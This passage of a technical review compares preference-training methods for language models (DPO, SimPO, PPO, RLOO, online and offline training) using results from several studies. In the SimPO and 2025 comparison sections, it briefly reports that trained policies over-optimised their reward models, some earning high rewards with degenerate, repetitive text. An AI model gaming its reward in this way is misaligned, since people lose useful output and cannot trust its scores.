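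Their comparison separates the effect of using full rankings from the effect of changing the loss. They trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and measured how well its average log-probabilities reproduced the order of held-out answers. The rank correlation was 0.100 with DPO on pairs, 0.113 with DPO adapted to full rankings, and 0.149 with the total-variation loss on the same rankings. Changing the loss helped more than adding rankings, and two other models showed the same pattern.

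Total-variation training also improved the policies' answers. Across four models, GPT-4.1-mini preferred them to the starting model's answers 55% to 95% of the time, compared with 49% to 69% for ranked DPO. A reward model supplied all the rankings, and the starting models had no instruction tuning. The results are good evidence that DPO's loss isn't the best one for ranked data, but the experiments didn't include IPO, ORPO, SimPO or the usual form of KTO.

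### What happens when SimPO's objective goes online

SimPO has no KL penalty, yet its policies stayed reasonably close to their starting models. Meng and colleagues attribute this to low learning rates, varied training data and the robustness of large language models, but warn that a policy could in principle reach a low loss while its text degenerates.

Çağatan and Akgün looked for the objective behind SimPO, much as the KL-penalised objective lies behind DPO. Apart from the averaging and the margin, which they treat as practical additions, SimPO's loss follows from maximising

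E[ r(x, y) ] + α · H(π)

where H is the policy's entropy, a bonus for spreading probability widely. The best policy is

π*(y | x) = exp( r(x, y) / α ) / Z(x)

DPO's version of this formula also includes the reference model's probability, which is tiny for gibberish. SimPO's version leaves it out, so texts with the same score are equally likely. Nonsense answers are so numerous that, with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and α at 0.1, the best policy over five-token answers would write mostly gibberish even if every nonsense answer scored −5 and Canberra scored 0.1. SimPO can work only because training on a fixed set of sensible answers leaves the policy far from this optimum.

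Online training removes that protection. Çağatan and Akgün used RLOO to train Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries. They replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, averaged over tokens as in SimPO. At a learning rate that worked well with the KL penalty, all three models quickly over-optimised the reward model. At a tenth of that rate, the smallest and largest models trained stably. The 2.8-billion-parameter model failed even at a twentieth of the original rate and never improved on its starting point.

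The entropy bonus doesn't seem to have helped where training was stable, since the smallest model did about as well without it. The bonus grew during that model's failed runs and shrank during its stable ones. Reversing the sign to penalize entropy prevented the failure in the smallest model but not in the 2.8-billion-parameter one.

Çağatan and Akgün attribute the difference to how the two terms respond to drift. As the policy moves away from the reference model, the KL penalty grows and pulls it back. The entropy bonus is larger for less likely answers, so it doesn't pull the policy back. Tightening PPO-style clipping to a range of 0.0001 didn't stop the drift in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Each setting was run only once, so the odd result that the middle-sized model was the least stable may be due to chance, but that model failed at every bonus strength they tried.

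They also suggest why SimPO can work offline without a reference model. In DPO, the reference model contributes the difference between its log-probabilities for the two answers. When Çağatan and Akgün tracked the average of this difference during a DPO run, it stayed within a narrow range, so a fixed margin like SimPO's γ can stand in for it. Unlike the reference model, though, a fixed margin can't adjust to each pair.

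## Head-to-head tests of methods with and without a reward model

DPO and PPO usually differ in more than whether they use a separate reward model, so comparing them usually doesn't show whether the reward model is worth using. PPO trains online, while DPO usually trains offline. PPO also has more settings, so the result can depend on how long researchers spent tuning them.

*DDO-RM* (2026) presents another method that trains a reward model first. The paper treats DPO as a useful reference point but not a like-for-like comparison, because DPO has no explicit reward model. According to the paper, the fair test for such a method is against PPO with the same reward model and prompts and a matched number of generated answers. DPO can meet that standard only if it also gets a reward model, as it does in its online versions.

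### Different verdicts in 2024

Ahmadian and colleagues included DPO in their comparison of PPO, REINFORCE and RLOO. GPT-4 preferred DPO's answers to the reference answers in 66.6% of comparisons on summaries, 39.0% on dialogues with Pythia and 61.9% on dialogues with Llama. DPO was 1 point behind PPO on summaries, but 10 points ahead on dialogues with Pythia and 30 points ahead with Llama. It was behind RLOO on all three. The strength of the case for a reward model therefore seems to depend on which reinforcement learning method uses it.

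The 30-point gap is hard to interpret, because PPO's answers in the Llama dialogues were unusually short, while DPO's averaged 104 tokens.

The same experiments compared RLOO and RAFT more cleanly, since both used the same reward model and generated the same number of answers. With two answers per prompt, RLOO's average win rate over the three set-ups was 61.3% and RAFT's was 56.1%. With four, the figures were 61.9% and 59.5%. RAFT's performance also fell more when the researchers added random noise to the scores, because RAFT keeps only the highest-scoring answer and noise can change which answer that is.

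Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, found that PPO did better than DPO on Anthropic's dialogues. GPT-4 compared answers from 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models trained with each method. It rated PPO's answer better 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, and the rest as ties.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, also found that PPO did better, but by a much smaller margin. They started from the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 and used the same comparisons for DPO as for training PPO's reward model. The table shows average scores on 11 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, programming, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. Tülu 2 scored 56.8 before preference training.

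| Source of comparisons | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic's dialogues | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO outscored DPO on every dataset, by an average of 0.7 points. The dataset mattered far more than the method, since DPO's score varied by 6.3 points across the five datasets. DPO trained on UltraFeedback scored higher than PPO trained on any of the other four.

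PPO's lead also varied by skill. On average, it scored 2.9 points higher than DPO on programming but 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. Its average lead of 2.3 points on safety came almost entirely from the Chatbot Arena dataset, where the PPO model scored 79.4 and the DPO model 67.3. On the other four datasets, their safety scores were within a point of each other.

### Data quality and tuning

A small dataset can work about as well as a much larger one. With DPO, training on 9,270 comparisons from a dataset called HelpSteer produced an average score of 58.0, compared with 58.1 for 158,530 of Anthropic's comparisons. HelpSteer's annotators rated aspects of each answer separately, such as how helpful it was. UltraFeedback has both separate ratings like these and an overall rating for each answer. Ranking its answers by the average of the separate ratings instead of the overall rating raised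 the score from 60.3 to 61.0.

A better reward model improved the trained policy only slightly. Ivison and colleagues replaced a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one, which was much better at picking the best of 16 answers. The average score of the policy trained with it rose from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly because of gains in school maths. PPO can also train on prompts for which nobody has compared answers, but adding maths and programming prompts slightly lowered the average score.

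The researchers repeated the main comparison with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. DPO scored 64.1, PPO with an equally large reward model 64.9, and PPO with a 70-billion-parameter one 65.8. (The paper's text describes DPO as the better method here, but its own results table has PPO ahead.)

Tuning can reverse a verdict. Xu and colleagues trained a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model on APPS, a set of programming problems, and counted a problem as solved if one of five programs passed its tests. These are the results on the introductory problems:

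| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 38.6% |
| PPO, basic version | 18.0% |
| with normalised advantages | 38.1% |
| and larger batches | 42.3% |
| and a slowly updated reference model | 44.4% |
| Iterated DPO | 34.2% |

Each PPO row after the first adds one change to the row above. The basic version did much worse than both the starting model and iterated DPO, while the final version beat both. A team that stopped at the basic version would have reported that DPO was clearly better. But on dialogue, all three changes together raised PPO's average reward only from 0.706 to 0.718. DPO's was 0.611, so tuning doesn't explain PPO's lead there.

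The rewards in the programming experiments came from running test cases, so the results aren't evidence about learned reward models, but they do show that training on fixed answers can fail badly. On CodeContest, a harder set of problems, a model trained with DPO on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset solved none of the test problems and often wrote meaningless code. The starting model had solved 15.2%, and the model trained with PPO solved 22.4%.

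### Fixed answers and fresh ones

Xu and colleagues give a theoretical reason for such failures. They prove that every policy PPO could find with a reward model fitted to the comparisons also minimises DPO's loss, but that other policies do too. Suppose the only comparison prefers Canberra to Sydney, and the reference model never answers "Kangaroo". A policy would minimise DPO's loss if it answered "Kangaroo" 90% of the time, "Canberra" 10% of the time and never "Sydney". PPO can't produce this policy, because the KL penalty on "Kangaroo" would be infinite.

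This extreme case doesn't arise in real language models, because they give every answer some probability, but a milder version does. In a test with small neural networks and eight possible answers, DPO raised the probability of one answer from 0.11 to 0.23, even though that answer was missing from the comparisons. PPO kept such answers unlikely. It generates answers during training, so it can apply the KL penalty to answers missing from the dataset.

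Iterated DPO is an attempt to get the same benefit while keeping DPO's loss. The current policy writes new answers, a reward model ranks them, DPO trains on the resulting pairs, and the cycle repeats. Xu and colleagues tested it on a safety dataset with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model:

| Training | Safe answers |
|---|---|
| DPO on the original pairs | 55.4% |
| after fine-tuning on the dataset's safe answers | 71.8% |
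| and without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% |
| and without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% |
| Iterated DPO, one round | 86.7% |
| Iterated DPO, two rounds | 99.7% |
| PPO after the same fine-tuning | 99.6% |

After two rounds of new answers, DPO matched PPO on safety. Filtering the old pairs closed most of the gap without any new answers, so the original data caused part of DPO's shortfall. The task also required helpfulness, and on that measure the iterated DPO policies still scored much lower than PPO's, according to a separate evaluation model.

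Iterated DPO narrowed the gap with PPO on Anthropic's dialogues, but GPT-4 still preferred PPO's answer more often, 36% of the time to 28%. These tests can't show how much of the improvement came from fresh answers, because iterated DPO also added a reward model.

### The same answers in a different order

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) came closer to separating the two in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used the IPO loss for both online and offline training, so the update rule was the same. An 11-billion-parameter preference model replaced human judges and labelled the original answers in four datasets. Offline training used those labels directly. For online training, the researchers first fitted a smaller preference model to the same labels, then used it to rank the policy's new answers.

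Online training did better than offline training on all four datasets at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and its best policies were also better. This result is more convincing because offline training had the advantage of labels that came straight from the final judge. The researchers also tried many settings for offline training but only one for online training.

They then saved every pair from an online run, with the smaller model's rankings, and trained a new policy on those pairs offline. Training on the pairs in their original order would repeat the online run exactly. When the researchers shuffled the pairs, the new policy did little better than one trained on the original dataset, except on Chatbot Arena data, where it came close to the online result.

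Both runs used the same answers and rankings, so a better judge can't explain the difference. Shuffling destroyed the match between the pairs and the policy training on them. Once a policy has stopped answering "Sydney", it learns little from another comparison between Canberra and Sydney, but it can still learn from comparing two answers it might write. Light shuffling did no harm, so the answers needn't come from the very latest version of the policy.

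Offline training on pairs written by a finished online policy barely improved on the starting model, even though these answers were much better than the original ones. Pairs with at least one answer from the starting model worked better. Increasing the policy's size, up to 11 billion parameters, reduced the gap between online and ordinary offline training only slowly.

The result depends on the loss. When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with plain imitation of the better answer in each pair, shuffled pairs worked about as well as online training. Timing therefore seems to matter more for losses that also make the worse answer less likely.

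### A larger comparison in 2025

If fresh answers and a reward model explain most of PPO's lead, DPO should catch up when it has both. Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, provide a test. Their DPO collects new preferences during training, so it is an online method. The study covers 18 algorithms and more than 3,500 training runs, all with 2-billion-parameter Gemma models. The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter Gemma judge preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting model's:

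| Method | Reddit summaries | Anthropic's dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69% | 69% |
| Online DPO | 69% | 69% |
| Imitating the best of several answers | 68% | 58% |
| REINFORCE | 64% | 67% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |

Online DPO matched REINFORCE with a baseline and beat PPO by 10 or 11 points. It also beat PPO on both tasks when a smaller model judged the answers. These results support the idea that DPO's loss does not itself hurt performance, but they aren't evidence for DPO in its usual offline form.

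PPO's poor results may again be partly due to tuning. Each algorithm had the same limited search over three values for each of three settings, which for PPO were the learning rate, the weight of the KL penalty and the sampling temperature. The search didn't include batch size or normalised advantages, the changes that had fixed PPO's poor results on programming problems.

The measurements are also rough. With 200 prompts, a win rate near 69% has a margin of error of more than 6 points either way, and the judge was right only about 70% of the time. Spangher and colleagues warn that some policies earned high rewards by producing degenerate text. One of their sample summaries is a single word fragment repeated dozens of times.

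### The puzzle of the redundant reward model

All these online methods use a model to judge new answers. That model's only information about people's preferences comes from the comparisons that offline DPO could use directly. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that this makes the success of two-stage training puzzling. The data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, implies that passing data through a reward model can lose information about human preferences but can't add any. Sampling new answers from the policy doesn't add any either, because no person judges them.

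They prove that under ideal conditions the two routes lead to the same policy. The argument follows from DPO's derivation. Suppose the reward model can represent exactly the same scores as a policy's implicit reward. Fitting it to the comparisons is then the same problem as DPO, with the same solution. If DPO's solution is the policy π̂, the reward model's scores are β · log(π̂ / π_ref). The best policy for those scores, with a KL penalty of strength β, is

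π_ref(y | x) · exp( log( π̂(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ) = π̂(y | x)

Reinforcement learning reaches the same policy as DPO, but less directly. The proof assumes that both kinds of training find the exact optimum and that the network can represent the best policy.

The researchers then built an experiment as close to these conditions as they could. They used Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters and about 93,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries. The reward model started from the same fine-tuned network as the policy, with only a linear head added, and trained on the same comparisons. For online training, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair. The offline and online policies both trained with DPO, using the same settings and number of updates.

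Online training still did better, with a win rate 10 to 12 points higher when GPT-4o was the judge. The gap stayed about the same with smaller fractions of the data. A round of online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, even though the reward model had learned from the same comparisons.

This "online" training generated all its answers once, before the updates began, so they were less fresh than the answers in Tang's. But the researchers had spent a lot of time tuning offline DPO, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain why it did worse.

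### Is judging simpler than writing?

Swamy and colleagues consider several explanations before proposing their own. One is that extra answers make the search for a good policy easier, even if they carry no new information. But the win rate hardly changed when the researchers added prompts from another part of the dataset, nearly tripling the number of online pairs. Another explanation is that offline DPO can't control drift from the reference model. The experiment used the same form of penalty for both kinds of training, so this can't be the full explanation.

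Their explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. They illustrate the difference with a maze. To recognise a good route, a model only has to learn to check that the route reaches the exit without crossing a wall. To produce one, it has to learn which way to turn at every junction. If neural networks need less data to learn simpler rules, the comparisons may be enough to train a good judge but not a good writer. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are best for some simple judge, while offline DPO searches among all policies.

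Training with DPO still involves solving the harder problem, even though its policy can be called a reward model. The token-by-token derivation showed that the log-ratio at each token includes the value of everything that could follow, so learning that log-ratio amounts to learning how to write.

Several results fit this account. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as reward models as large as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries doesn't require a large network. Reward models with a linear head were also better than implicit rewards at predicting held-out human choices and at picking the best summary from a set.

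The researchers also tested what happens when judging is no longer simpler than writing. First they asked for two-word summaries, which need little planning. GPT-4o supplied the comparisons, and online training improved on offline DPO by about 1 point at most. Then they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference written by a person. A model has to know the reference summary to judge by that measure, and a model that knows it can write it out. Online training brought no improvement in this test.

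The prediction behind these tests was risky and came true, but other explanations remain possible. In the two-word test, the policy may have had few distinct answers to choose from, which would have given online training little to learn from. Another of the paper's experiments suggests that where the answers come from matters. The researchers replaced the human comparisons with pairs of summaries written by the starting model and judged by GPT-4o. Offline DPO on those pairs did about as well as a first round of online training. If a simpler judge were the only advantage of online training, online training should have done better here too.

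A second round, starting from the offline DPO policy, still helped. That fits the simpler-judge account, but it also fits the view that a policy learns most from answers it is currently likely to write. Tang's shuffling experiment, which kept the answers and judgements the same, favours the second view. The two accounts can both be true, because new answers help only if the reward model is good at judging them.

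Razin and colleagues use their route-finding puzzle to argue that the difficulty of writing does not explain why implicit rewards generalise worse. They attribute it instead to dependence on particular tokens. This could also explain the ROUGE-L result, since sensitivity to particular tokens should do no harm when the score is based on exact words.

No experiment has decisively tested either account. Swamy and colleagues predict that the gap would disappear with enough human comparisons, but the available data wasn't enough to make it shrink. They also expect a larger gap on tasks that require long-range planning, such as agent tasks.

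### What developers use

Developers' choices partly match these experiments. Swamy and colleagues observed in 2025 that reports on the most capable models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, almost always describe a separate reward model followed by online reinforcement learning. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 also train on their own newly generated answers. These models are weaker evidence about human preferences, because a program can check many of the answers to maths and programming problems.

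DPO has been most popular for models with openly available weights. Ivison and colleagues list Tülu 2, Zephyr and Mixtral-Instruct among the models trained with it, and cite its ease of use as a reason. But they recommend PPO with a large reward model. Their recipe also uses no human comparisons, since the UltraFeedback ratings that worked best came from a language model.

An algorithm's name is therefore not enough to tell how a model learned human preferences. "DPO" may mean training on old human comparisons, or on new answers that a reward model ranked. "Reinforcement learning" may use a reward model fitted to people's choices, or a program that checks answers. A training report would also have to specify who or what wrote the answers, who or what judged them, and whether the policy wrote new ones as it improved.
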